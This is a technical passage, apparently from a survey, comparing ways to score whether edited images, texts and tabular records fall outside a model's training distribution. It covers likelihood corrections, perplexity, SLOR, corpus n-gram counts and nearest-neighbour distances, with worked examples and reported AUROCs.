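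The score can also be read as a likelihood ratio. Only a limited number of images can have short codes, so a compressor that stores an image in B bits in effect assigns it probability 2^(−B). Calling that probability p₀(x), we get d × S(x) = log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]. The score is positive when the general-purpose compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. Serrà and colleagues mention zero as a possible threshold but evaluate the score only by AUROC. The correction assumes the trained model's advantage over the compressor is largest on images like those in its training data.

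On single images, with FLIF as the compressor and Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers, from 0.024 to 1.000 for images of one constant colour, and from 0.621 to 0.863 for celebrity faces. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in other classes. The AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and barely changed with an autoregressive model (0.526 to 0.535).

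The choice of compressor can determine whether the score works. With the CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.787 using PNG, 0.974 using JPEG2000 and 0.950 using FLIF. With a Glow model trained on clothes, the AUROC for handwritten digits was 0.841 using PNG, 0.493 using JPEG2000 and 0.997 using FLIF. JPEG2000 was therefore the best of the three in the first case and no better than chance in the second. A larger generative model also improved the score.

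Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the normal set. With Glow, the score separated these from held-out CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.618, although the two sets should be indistinguishable. Part of the score therefore reflects whether the model saw an image in training, which is another reason to use a held-out reference set.

Bomatter and colleagues tried the correction with PNG and a newer flow model. When they trained the model on faces, the AUROC was 0.224 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.077 for house numbers, both worse than with uncorrected likelihood. Under the correction's formula, the house-number result means that the face model saved more bits over PNG on house numbers than on faces, which contradicts the correction's main assumption.

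### Comparing the likelihood with a second model's

A second generative model can take the compressor's place. As Serrà and colleagues describe it, Ren and colleagues (2019) blame the misleading likelihoods on background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. They train a background model on randomly altered copies of the training images, and score an image by

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_bg(x)

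where p is the ordinary model and p_bg the background model. If the log-likelihood is roughly a sum of a background part and an object part, and both models learned the background equally well, the subtraction leaves only the object part. Low values of LLR are then suspicious. The reported AUROC was 0.997 for digits against clothes and 0.912 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

The method requires choosing how much to alter the copies and how strongly to penalise large weights in the background model. If the copies are altered too little, the background model learns the objects too, and the useful part of the likelihood cancels along with the rest. If they are altered too much, the background model no longer learns the same background as the first model.

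Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets its second model by fine-tuning the first on the image in question, then measures how much the image's likelihood improves. This requires an optimisation run for every image. Choi and colleagues (2018) train several models, average their log-likelihoods and subtract the variance between models, because they expect the models to disagree more about outliers. They reported an AUROC of 1.000 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this with five Glow models. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 with five of their newer models, which disagreed about as much on house numbers as on CIFAR-10 photographs.

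### Accounting for volume through intrinsic dimension

A region can have very high density and still contain almost no probability. Suppose a model assigns one millionth of its probability to nearly blank images and the rest to photographs. If the blank images vary 100 times less than the photographs in 2,000 of the 3,072 directions and equally in the others, the density at the centre of the blank images is higher than at the centre of the photographs by a factor of 100^2000 / 10^6, or 10^3994. The model would still generate a blank image only about once in a million samples.

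According to Bomatter and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) use this idea by combining an image's likelihood with an estimate of its local intrinsic dimension (roughly, how many ways the image could vary). A high likelihood with a low intrinsic dimension marks an image to which the model assigns high density but which it would almost never produce. The method is well suited to the failure on blank and blurred images, and unlike typicality, it doesn't penalise a high likelihood by itself.

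Estimating the intrinsic dimension with a normalizing flow is computationally demanding because it requires the full Jacobian, which has about 9.4 million entries for a small colour image of 3,072 values. The computation is manageable for Glow, whose layers have a restricted form, but Bomatter and colleagues consider it prohibitive for modern flows.

### Testing the latent vector value by value

A continuous normalizing flow gradually transforms noise into an image, and running it backwards gives the image's latent vector. If the model is perfect and the image comes from the training distribution, the vector's values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One image therefore supplies 3,072 draws, and the test doesn't need a batch of images.

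The simplest check measures whether the vector is about √3,072 from the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a version of this with Glow and CIFAR-10, and it flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers. The score that Bomatter and colleagues propose instead combines two statistics. The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the sorted values z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ with a normal distribution:

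A = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

Here D is the number of values, the sum runs over i from 1 to D, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z. The second statistic is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. The power spectrum measures how strongly the vector varies at each spatial frequency. The ratio is about 1 for independent noise and rises when the vector contains a regular pattern.

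The vector of 3,072 ones, which the typicality test accepts, has a very large A because its values have no spread. Sorting 3,072 draws from a normal distribution in ascending order leaves A and the density unchanged but makes the spectrum very uneven.

To combine the statistics, the method converts each one to the fraction of held-out images with a lower value, then takes the larger fraction. Flagging every image above 0.95 would give more than the intended 5% false alarms, about 9.75% if the two statistics were independent. The method uses a second held-out set to correct for this. Bomatter and colleagues prove a bound on the false alarm rate, but it is loose. With 5,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, it allows a rate up to about 15 percentage points above the chosen one. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the actual rate was close to the chosen one.

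All AUROCs below are for single images, and the complexity correction uses PNG. DoSE, an earlier method, estimates how common an image's likelihood and its two components are among the training images.

| Model trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Complexity correction | Latent-vector test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
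| CIFAR-10 | faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| Faces | house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

Bomatter and colleagues also applied 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 photographs. The latent-vector test averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It was weakest on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64).

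The test also flags some ordinary photographs. A large patch of constant background stays visible in the latent vector, and the Anderson–Darling statistic becomes large even for images from CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that their network's architecture causes this. In an editing experiment, an original image with a plain sky could therefore fail the test before anyone edits it.

### Combining statistics from a diffusion trajectory

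A diffusion model can partly restore an image after someone adds noise to it, and the restoration tends to be worse for unfamiliar images. In the method of Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the model denoises the image at several noise levels. At each level σ, the method compares the noisy image x_σ with the restored image D_σ(x_σ) using several measures:

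φ_σ,m(x) = d_m(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ))

The measures d_m include the average squared pixel difference, structural similarity, a perceptual distance computed by a neural network, and differences between histograms of local texture. With N noise levels and M measures, each image yields N × M numbers. An isolation forest, fit only on normal images, combines these numbers into a single outlier score. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that are isolated after few splits.

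In a test with ImageNet as the normal set and eight kinds of outliers, the diffusion method had an average AUROC of 0.728 on single images. The best competing detector, which uses a classifier's internal activations, had 0.653. With CIFAR-10 as the normal set, a similar activation-based detector scored higher than the diffusion method, 0.842 to 0.826.

One kind of outlier was an ImageNet photograph with part of it blacked out. The full set of measures had an AUROC of 0.767 on these images. Texture histograms alone did better, at 0.898, and squared pixel difference alone did worse, at 0.482. However, a researcher who picks the best measure after seeing the results will overestimate how well it works. Horizontally flipped photographs had an AUROC of 0.507, close to chance, which is arguably correct because a mirrored photograph of a dog still looks like an ordinary photograph.

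Jaziri and colleagues also prove that any one-number score misses some changes in the distribution of images, extending a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues. Moving probability between two groups of images that share a score leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Doing this at many score values gives a different distribution of images, but a test based on the score flags them no more often than normal ones. The same argument applies to the isolation forest's output. However, the proof only involves moving probability among images that the training distribution could already produce, so it doesn't imply that an impossible picture will pass.

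Image resizing can also distort these benchmarks. Bomatter and colleagues report an example with DiffPath, a detector based on the speed and curvature of an image's path through a diffusion model. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged, but 0.502 when the larger images were shrunk instead. The detector had apparently picked up the blur from enlargement. Edited images, originals and reference images should therefore all be resized the same way and saved in the same file format.

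### Choosing a score for an edited image

The black patch is the only local edit in these experiments. The other entries below are inferences from how the scores work and from tests on whole images. They assume the researcher also scores the original input and looks at the paired difference.

| Score | Smoothed region | Pasted object | Changed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Unreliable, may even improve | Weak | Depends on the amount of detail |
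| Complexity correction | Should rise | Little change if the object is familiar | Little change if the texture is familiar |
| Background-model ratio | Probably weak | Might respond to an odd combination | Unclear |
| Intrinsic dimension | Should flag large regions | Little change | Little change |
| Latent-vector test | Should flag large flat regions | Unclear | Should flag artefacts in fine detail |
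| Diffusion trajectory | Tested on black patches only (0.767) | May respond to the seam | Unclear |

Typicality is a poor choice for detecting a smoothed region. If the original is more detailed than the average photograph, smoothing moves its likelihood towards the average and its typicality score improves. The complexity correction and the intrinsic-dimension method are designed to address this failure. In tests by Serrà and colleagues, the complexity correction separated constant-colour images perfectly, but the study did not include partly smoothed photographs. When Bomatter and colleagues applied Gaussian blur to whole images, the AUROC was 0.82 for DoSE, 0.75 for the latent-vector test, 0.68 for typicality and 0.20 for likelihood. A small smoothed patch would probably be harder to detect with any of these scores.

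A pasted object is harder still, because each part of the image may be familiar. If a toaster is pasted into a meadow, a model trained on ImageNet can predict the pixels of both the toaster and the grass quite well, so a score dominated by local detail will change mainly along the seam. A background-model ratio could in principle detect that toasters don't belong in meadows, if the main model has learned which objects occur together and the background model hasn't. None of the experiments above tests this. To find out whether a score responds only to the seam, the researcher can cut out the original image's own object and paste it back in the same place. If this image scores as high as the one with the toaster, the score mostly reflects the pasting rather than the toaster.

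Geirhos's cat with elephant skin is an example of a changed texture. ImageNet contains elephants, so the trained model and the compressor may both encode the hide about as easily as they would on an elephant, and the complexity correction would then change little. The latent-vector test had AUROCs of 0.97 for JPEG compression and 0.95 for pixelation, where typicality had 0.44 and 0.57, so it may well respond to fine-scale traces of the style transfer, which are a side effect of the editing method. As a control, the researcher can use the same procedure to repaint the cat with another cat's fur. If the two repainted images get similar scores, the score reflects the repainting and not the conflict between shape and texture.

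## Scoring edited text by probability and perplexity

Scoring text avoids one problem with pixel densities, which is that they change when the coordinates are rescaled. A sentence is a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, so a language model assigns it a probability rather than a density. Language models are already trained to predict text, so computing this score requires no extra training. But a sentence's probability depends on its length, subject and meaning as well as on how odd its wording is, and a single edit can change all of these.

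### Four scores for a sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens before it. The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur. Since that product is tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, the usual scores are:

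total log-probability = Σ log p(wₙ | earlier tokens)

mean log-probability = (1/N) × total log-probability

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

SLOR = (1/N) Σ [log p(wₙ | earlier tokens) − log p(wₙ)]

SLOR stands for syntactic log-odds ratio. The term it subtracts, log p(wₙ), is the logarithm of the token's overall frequency in a large collection of text. SLOR therefore penalizes a rare word only slightly if the context makes it much more likely than usual.

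In a toy example, a model splits "The tree has lichen" into four tokens:

| Token | Probability in context | Overall frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 |
| tree | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 500 |
| has | 0.1 | 0.002 | 50 |
| lichen | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

The total log-probability is −13.8 nats and the mean is −3.45, so the perplexity is 31.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 32 equally likely tokens. The SLOR is 4.66. Replacing "lichen" with "leaves", which has a probability of 0.05 in this context and an overall frequency of 0.0001, lowers the perplexity to 11.9 but the SLOR only to 4.49. The lichen sentence therefore looks much stranger than the leaves sentence when scored by perplexity, but not when scored by SLOR.

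### One changed word in a long passage

Suppose an edit makes one token about 400 times less probable, which lowers its log-probability by 6 nats, and doesn't change the other tokens' probabilities. In a 20-token sentence, the mean log-probability falls by 0.3, so perplexity rises by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35. In a 200-token passage, the same edit raises perplexity by a factor of only 1.03. The perplexities of two ordinary film reviews can easily differ by more than that.

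*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) compares perplexity for whole documents, 30-word windows and individual tokens, and reports the widest spread at the token level. Averaging over tokens can also hide damage completely. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed language models, points out that lower probabilities on some tokens can cancel out higher ones elsewhere. For example, an edit that replaces a rare word with a common one but makes the next phrase awkward could leave perplexity unchanged.

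It is therefore better to score the affected tokens separately. As with an autoregressive image model, everything before the edit cancels in the paired difference in total log-probability, leaving one part from the edited tokens and another from all the later ones. These parts can have opposite signs. If someone changes "The moons emerge" to "The moon emerge", the edited word becomes more probable, because people write about one moon more often than several, but the unchanged word "emerge" becomes less probable, because it no longer agrees with its subject.

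The later tokens also add noise. If an edit randomly shifts the log-probability of each of the next 200 tokens by about 0.1 nats, the sum of those shifts has a standard deviation of 1.4 nats. A researcher can limit this noise by fixing in advance how many tokens after the edit to include.

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of sentences that differ at one pivotal token. It defines a token's perplexity as 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and subtracts one token's perplexity from the other's. The alternative is surprisal, which is −log p. An edit that lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.005 raises its perplexity by 198, while one that lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises its perplexity by 9,900. Surprisal rises by 4.6 nats in both cases. The paper uses perplexity rather than surprisal because very improbable tokens produce such spikes. Surprisal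 seems better for averaging over many edits, because a few rare words would dominate an average of perplexity differences and because the surprisals of successive tokens can be added.

### Message and wording in one number

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues work out what a sentence's probability consists of in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. In their account, a speaker has a message m and either puts it into words grammatically (g = 1) or makes a mistake (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is a sum over all messages and both outcomes:

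P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

If each message has exactly one grammatical wording and mistakes are rare, a grammatical string s gets nearly all its probability from its own message m, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m). A string one mistake away from a grammatical one gets roughly ε/K of the probability of the message it garbles, where ε is the chance of a mistake and K is the number of different mistakes the speaker could have made. With ε = 0.01 and K = 100, the string with the mistake is 10,000 times less probable than the grammatical one, a difference of 9.2 nats in log probability.

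That penalty can be smaller than the difference in probability between two messages. Hu and colleagues combine "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges", which gives eight strings. Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Earth has only one moon, so a message about several is improbable enough to outweigh the grammatical error.

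Hu and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used models ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3 with 70 billion. Most of the pairs came from existing collections of minimal pairs, in which a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one differ as little as possible.

The first prediction is that the two sentences in a pair should have correlated log-probabilities, since they share a message. The correlation was strong, and it weakened as the sentences grew further apart in meaning, as measured by comparing their embeddings from a separate network.

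The second prediction is that the difference in log-probability within a pair should follow the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. This held for English and Chinese sentences rated on a seven-point scale. In English, the agreement weakened when the sentences' meanings were less alike, as the theory implies. The Chinese results showed no clear pattern like this, perhaps because the Chinese pairs varied less in how well they matched.

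The third prediction, the most relevant to scoring edits, is that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are pooled without regard to their pairs. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in about 80% of pairs, but no score had an AUROC above 0.75 on the pooled sentences. Hu and colleagues tried total log-probability, mean log-probability, SLOR, and two versions of the total that subtract the log-probability a simpler model gives the same tokens. Mean log-probability and SLOR did best.

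The two figures differ only in what each sentence is compared with, which is its own partner in the first and a random ungrammatical sentence in the second. The drop is larger when messages vary more in log-probability. If the log-probabilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 nats, the difference between two random messages has a standard deviation of 14.1 nats, and a penalty of 9.2 nats yields an AUROC of 0.74. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 nats, the AUROC is 0.90.

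Leivada and colleagues (2024) took the overlap as evidence that probability does not measure what a model knows about grammar. If it did, they argued, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones, as people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. Hu and colleagues reply that a model can know the grammar and still produce the overlap, because it should also assign higher probability to likelier messages. Whoever is right, a perplexity threshold taken from a reference set will let through many badly worded edits about common topics and flag many well-formed edits about uncommon ones.

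### When the edit changes the message

Comparing an edited sentence's score with the original's cancels out the effect of meaning only if both sentences mean the same thing. This is roughly true for typos and changes of word order, but cue edits deliberately change the meaning by replacing the word that determines the right answer.

In Joshi and He's example, the hypothesis changes from "eating" to "drinking". Both versions are grammatical, so under the theory neither incurs a penalty for an error, and the whole difference in log-probability comes from their messages. After a premise about children eating a pizza, the message about eating is far more probable, so the edited hypothesis scores badly even though its wording is ordinary.

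An improbable message departs from the training distribution of a model trained on general text, but not necessarily from that of a classifier fine-tuned on MNLI. About a third of MNLI's training pairs are contradictions, so a general language model would assign a low probability to an edited contradictory pair even though the classifier was trained on thousands like it. The sensible comparison is with the same language model's scores for contradictory MNLI pairs held out from training.

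Changing names causes the same problem. Hu and colleagues note that a well-calibrated model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", since messages about an unspecified man are much more common than messages about a Cordelia. A researcher who replaces "He" with "Cordelia" to test for gender bias will therefore see the log-probability fall, but the fall is not evidence about whether the sentence is natural.

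Averaging over edits in both directions can remove part of the effect of word frequency. Suppose a model gives "best" a log-probability one nat higher than "worst", other things being equal, and lowers the log-probability of either word by three nats when the rest of the review points the opposite way. Changing "worst" to "best" in hostile reviews then changes the log-probability by 1 − 3 = −2 nats, and changing "best" to "worst" in favourable reviews changes it by −1 − 3 = −4 nats. The average, −3 nats, is the effect of the contradiction, which is what the researcher wants to know. The effects won't add up this neatly in real models, but the average should still be less affected by word frequency than either direction alone. It also helps to include a swap that keeps the meaning, such as "worst" to "poorest", to measure how much replacing a word changes the log-probability by itself.

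### Checking perplexity against a public training corpus

Perplexity is a model's estimate of how well its training text covers a sentence, and for most models nobody outside the company can check that estimate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a way to check it for one family of models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, which studies whether a model's internal activations still distinguish true statements from false ones after superficial changes. They added typos and stray punctuation to the statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered their clauses the way Yoda does in *Star Wars*. They then computed the average perplexity of each version under the model they were testing, to measure how far the statements had moved from its pretraining data.

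To validate that measure they used OLMo, a model whose developers published the pretraining corpus, called Dolma. It contains about three trillion tokens. A search tool returns the number of times any sequence of tokens occurs in it. For each statement, Haller and colleagues looked up every run of six consecutive tokens (a 6-gram) and computed

log-average count = log [(1/m) Σ c(gᵢ)]

where m is the number of 6-grams in the statement and c(gᵢ) is the number of times the i-th one occurs in the corpus. A high value means that the corpus contains many copies of the statement's phrases.

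Across versions of a dataset of simple true and false statements, log-average count and perplexity had a correlation of −0.69, so versions with more matching phrases tended to have lower perplexity, as expected. The correlation is based on only 12 points, each an average over a whole dataset, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to −0.9. It supports using perplexity to rank kinds of edit, but it doesn't show whether perplexity can rank two single sentences by how well the corpus covers them.

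Haller and colleagues also repeated their main analysis with counts in place of perplexity. They regressed the AUROC of their true-or-false detectors on each measure and compared standardised slopes. With counts, the slopes were 0.91 for a detector trained on activations and 0.36 for one that asks the model whether the statement is correct. With perplexity, they were −0.46 and −0.64. The signs differ because familiar text has high counts and low perplexity, so in both analyses unfamiliar statements are harder to classify. The paper describes the slopes from counts as larger in size, but that is true only of the detector trained on activations. The two perplexity slopes also match those it reports for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison may be between slopes from different models.

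Translation into French did not measurably raise perplexity, but it damaged the separation of true from false statements more than the change in perplexity would predict. Haller and colleagues had trained new detectors on the translated statements, so the damage did not come from using detectors that had never been trained on French. A plausible explanation is that the model has seen enough similar text to predict machine-translated French well, but represents the facts less clearly in French. If so, perplexity correctly indicated that the text was familiar, but the damage had a different cause.

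When the corpus is public, the counts can serve as a check on their own. Replacing one token changes at most six 6-grams, so a researcher can look up only those. The average count can mislead, because one common phrase can outweigh many that never occur. For example, a sentence of 15 tokens has ten 6-grams. If one of them occurs 1,000 times and the other nine never occur, the average is 100. If all ten occur ten times each, the average is 10.

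A count of zero is also weak evidence that an edited input is outside the training distribution. People constantly write new six-token sequences, and an exact search cannot distinguish a sensible new phrase from a garbled one. Shorter sequences match more often, but searching for them misses oddities that span several words. The same search is usually easier on a classifier's fine-tuning data, since datasets such as MNLI are public and small.

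### Text that a model has rewritten

Language models now write many of the edits, and their text tends to be more predictable than people's. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2024) reviews 66 studies of methods that alter a text so that its label changes. Perplexity, often computed with GPT-2, is a popular automatic measure of fluency in these studies. Some of the methods also use GPT-2 to discard their less fluent outputs, and these methods often score better on fluency, as expected when the same model filters and scores the text.

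In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) edited short biographies by changing a neural network's internal representation of them. One network turns the biography into a vector, a mathematical operation shifts the vector away from one gender or towards the other, and a second network turns the result back into text. They also ran the biographies through both networks without the operation, a baseline that every such study could use. The table gives average perplexities under two scoring models, Mistral-7B and GPT-2.

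| Text | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Reconstructed, no edit | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| Gender erased (LEACE) | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| Gender switched (MiMiC) | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| Gender switched, stronger (MiMiC+) | 19.14 | 48.84 |

The second row of the table shows that the pipeline alone cut perplexity by 20% under one model and by half under the other. Comparing only the originals with the edited versions would therefore make the edited biographies look more natural than the ones people wrote. Avitan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction simplifies the text. Blurring a photograph had a similar effect, raising its likelihood.

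The difference between an edited row and the reconstructed row is the effect of the edit alone. Under Mistral-7B, the edits raised average perplexity by between 0.12 and 0.97. Under GPT-2, the gender switches lowered it by 1.03 and 3.74. Which edit appears most natural also depends on the model, since the stronger switch has the highest perplexity of the three edits under Mistral-7B and the lowest under GPT-2.

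Part of the disagreement may come from averaging perplexities. Perplexity is an exponential, so one biography full of unusual names can have a value in the thousands and raise the whole set's mean. Averaging the texts' mean log-probabilities before exponentiating, or reporting medians, would reduce the effect of such outliers.

Human raters did not share the scoring models' preference for the edited text. Avitan and colleagues asked five native English speakers to compare originals with edited versions. The raters had no significant preference for most edits, but they found the original significantly more readable for both methods of switching a biography from female to male. Clumsy text can still score well. In one edited sample, a lawyer "was selected by her peers to be selected by Florida Super Lawyers", and the repeated phrase makes the later tokens easier to predict.

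*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) deliberately gave up minimal edits. It rewrote sentences from film reviews to reverse their sentiment, using a version of GPT-2 tuned on reviews of the opposite sentiment. A decoding method forced the output to keep certain content words from the original, such as "film" or "source material". The first version of the method starts from the longest neutral opening of the original sentence, and the second starts from only its first token. The paper used another language model, GPT-J, to compute perplexity. It also reported edit distance, which measures how much the text changed, and Distinct-2, the share of word pairs in the output that are unique.

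| Source of the edited text | Edit distance | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making minimal edits | 20 | 19.3 | 0.49 |
| Automatic removal or replacement | 8 | 29.1 | 0.56 |
| Automatic swaps for antonyms | 13 | 65.6 | 0.58 |
| Rewrite from neutral opening | 48 | 12.7 | 0.45 |
| Rewrite from first token | 89 | 14.1 | 0.38 |
| Rewrite with no required words | 97 | 4.6 | 0.32 |

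The freer rewrites have lower perplexity than any of the minimal edits, including those that people made. This comparison somewhat favours the freer rewrites because their decoding method searches for a high-probability continuation, which is close to optimising for low perplexity, even if a different model does the scoring. The antonym method's score, the worst in the table, may be partly due to formatting. In the printed examples, the method outputs lower-case text without apostrophes ("i can t wait"), which would raise perplexity however good the antonym was.

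The rewrites have a more serious defect for testing which feature a model relies on. Each one changes dozens of characters, so if a classifier's answer changes, no one can attribute the change to a particular word. Howard and colleagues also checked a random sample by hand and found that only about half of the rewrites from neutral openings had reversed the sentiment. A low perplexity does not show that an edit changed what it was meant to change, so that needs a separate check.

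### Repetition, rare subjects and split words

In the table above, the text with the lowest perplexity is also the least varied. Repetitive text scores well much as a flat image scores higher than real photographs. Once a phrase has appeared, a language model can give it a higher probability of appearing again, and after a few repeats it can predict the next one almost perfectly.

Suppose a 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 30, or 3.4 nats per token, appears ten times in a row. If the model predicts each token of the nine repeats with about 90% probability, each of those tokens contributes only 0.1 nats. The average is then (3.4 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.43 nats, a perplexity of 1.5, although no reader would take the passage for natural text. The same can happen in an editing experiment if a rewriting model gets stuck in a loop, or if a researcher replaces each word in a long run with the same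 placeholder.

Counting repeated token pairs detects this. The pasted passage has 199 pairs of neighbouring tokens, at most 20 of them distinct, so its Distinct-2 is at most about 0.10. The measure falls as a text gets longer, because common word pairs recur, so it is best to compare an edited text with an original of similar length. Two-sided limits on perplexity would also flag the passage, for the same reasons as with images.

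The opposite error occurs with natural text about rare subjects, which can score too low. SLOR was meant to correct this, and it does for the toy sentence about lichen, but its advantage in Hu and colleagues' pooled test was modest. They point out that one can also construct test sets that defeat a correction for word frequency, for example by using only common words in the grammatical sentences and only rare words in the ungrammatical ones. SLOR also gives a rare word more credit when a tokenizer splits it than it gives an equally expected word that is a single token. If "lichenologist" becomes three tokens, the second and third are nearly certain after the first but rare in text overall, so both add large positive terms to the score.

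Split words also cause a problem for perplexity. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares several models' perplexities to detect false statements in generated text, explains that the first piece of a word is usually hard to predict and the remaining pieces easy. A model that splits words into more pieces therefore gets a lower average for the same words. Suppose two models give a word a probability of 0.001. The first treats it as one token, with a perplexity of 1,000. The second splits it into pieces with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.5, so its average perplexity for the word is 31.6. To correct for this, the paper takes the highest perplexity among a word's pieces. Another remedy is to divide the total log-probability by the number of words or characters, which is the same for every model.

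Edits can cause this effect within a single model. A typo such as "eatnig" may turn one token into three, which lowers the total log-probability but also raises the number of tokens it is divided by, so the mean understates the damage. The total, however, falls when an edit lengthens the text, even if the added words are faultless. Five added words at 3 nats each lower it by 15 nats. When an edit changes the number of tokens, a researcher should report both the change in the total and the number of tokens added or removed.

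Perplexity is also a poor proxy for readers' opinions. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by language models, on 11 qualities. Perplexity's strongest correlation with any of these ratings was −0.23, for effectiveness. People slightly preferred predictable stories, but perplexity explains only about 5% of the variation in the ranking. The study concerned creativity, and presumably few of the stories were garbled, so it doesn't rule out a stronger link between perplexity and naturalness.

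### The tested model or an independent one

Researchers have to choose which model's probabilities to use. Haller and colleagues used those of the model under test, which suits the check because the concern is that this particular model has not seen such text. These probabilities aren't always available. RoBERTa, which Joshi and He tested, predicts hidden words from the context on both sides and gives no left-to-right probabilities. For such models, Wang and colleagues describe a substitute that hides each token in turn and compares the model's error on the altered copies with its error on the full sentence. Many commercial chatbots don't provide probabilities for the user's text.

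Using the tested model to compute perplexity also creates two biases. First, originals taken from a public benchmark may have been in the model's training data. A model that has memorised a sentence gives it a very low perplexity, so any edit, however natural, looks like a big step away from the distribution. An independent model trained before the benchmark existed doesn't have this problem. Second, if the tested model is insensitive to some kind of oddity, its perplexity won't reflect that oddity, much as Li and colleagues' classifier failed to separate dogs from cats.

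An independent model's scores reflect its own training distribution, which may differ from the tested model's. GPT-2 will assign low probability to any product or event that appeared after 2019, even if it appears many times in the tested model's training data. The choice of scorer can also reverse a ranking, as it did for Avitan and colleagues' biographies. Picking the largest model available does not prevent these problems, since neither GPT-2 nor the far larger Llama-3 exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 on the pooled sentences of Hu and colleagues. An open model such as OLMo is a good second scorer because researchers can check its perplexities against counts in its training data.

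Scoring with both kinds of model takes little compute, and differences between their scores can indicate gaps in either model's training data. If an edited legal question has high perplexity under the tested model but low perplexity under OLMo, the wording is probably ordinary, and the tested model's training data may contain little legal text. If perplexity is low under the tested model but high under OLMo, the tested model may have been trained on documents that OLMo's corpus lacks. To keep the comparison fair, both models should receive the text in the format used in the experiment, which for a chatbot includes the markers between turns.

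## Measuring distance to training examples

Likelihood and perplexity depend on a generative model fitted to the training data. A researcher can also measure how far an edited input is from the closest training examples. Most work on these distance scores concerns tabular data, where each input is a record, such as a loan application listing the applicant's age, income and type of job. The edited input is usually a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the record that makes the model being explained give a different answer. A search algorithm looks for a small change that does this, but the result may not make sense. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling a rejected applicant to earn a negative amount of money.

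### Mean distance to the nearest neighbours

The simplest score averages the distances from the edited input x to its k nearest training examples, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎:

D(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, x₍ᵢ₎)

Suppose the training examples are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and D is the mean distance from an input to its k = 2 nearest training examples. An edited input at 7 is at distances 3 and 4 from its two nearest training examples, so D = 3.5. An edited input at 2.5 is 0.5 away from both 2 and 3, so D = 0.5. The ordinary inputs used for comparison must be held out from the training examples, because a training example's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance 0.

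An edit can't change D by more than the size of the edit, because moving a point changes its distance to any training example by at most the distance moved. Slightly changing a few values in a record will therefore hardly change D, even if no natural record combines the new values. So a small paired difference in D may mean only that the edit was small.

### Local outlier factor, step by step

Training data are usually denser in some places than in others, and D does not account for this. If the training set also has points at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, an edited input at 125 has D = 5. This is larger than the 3.5 of the input at 7, even though 125 is in the middle of a group of training points and 7 is outside its nearest group.

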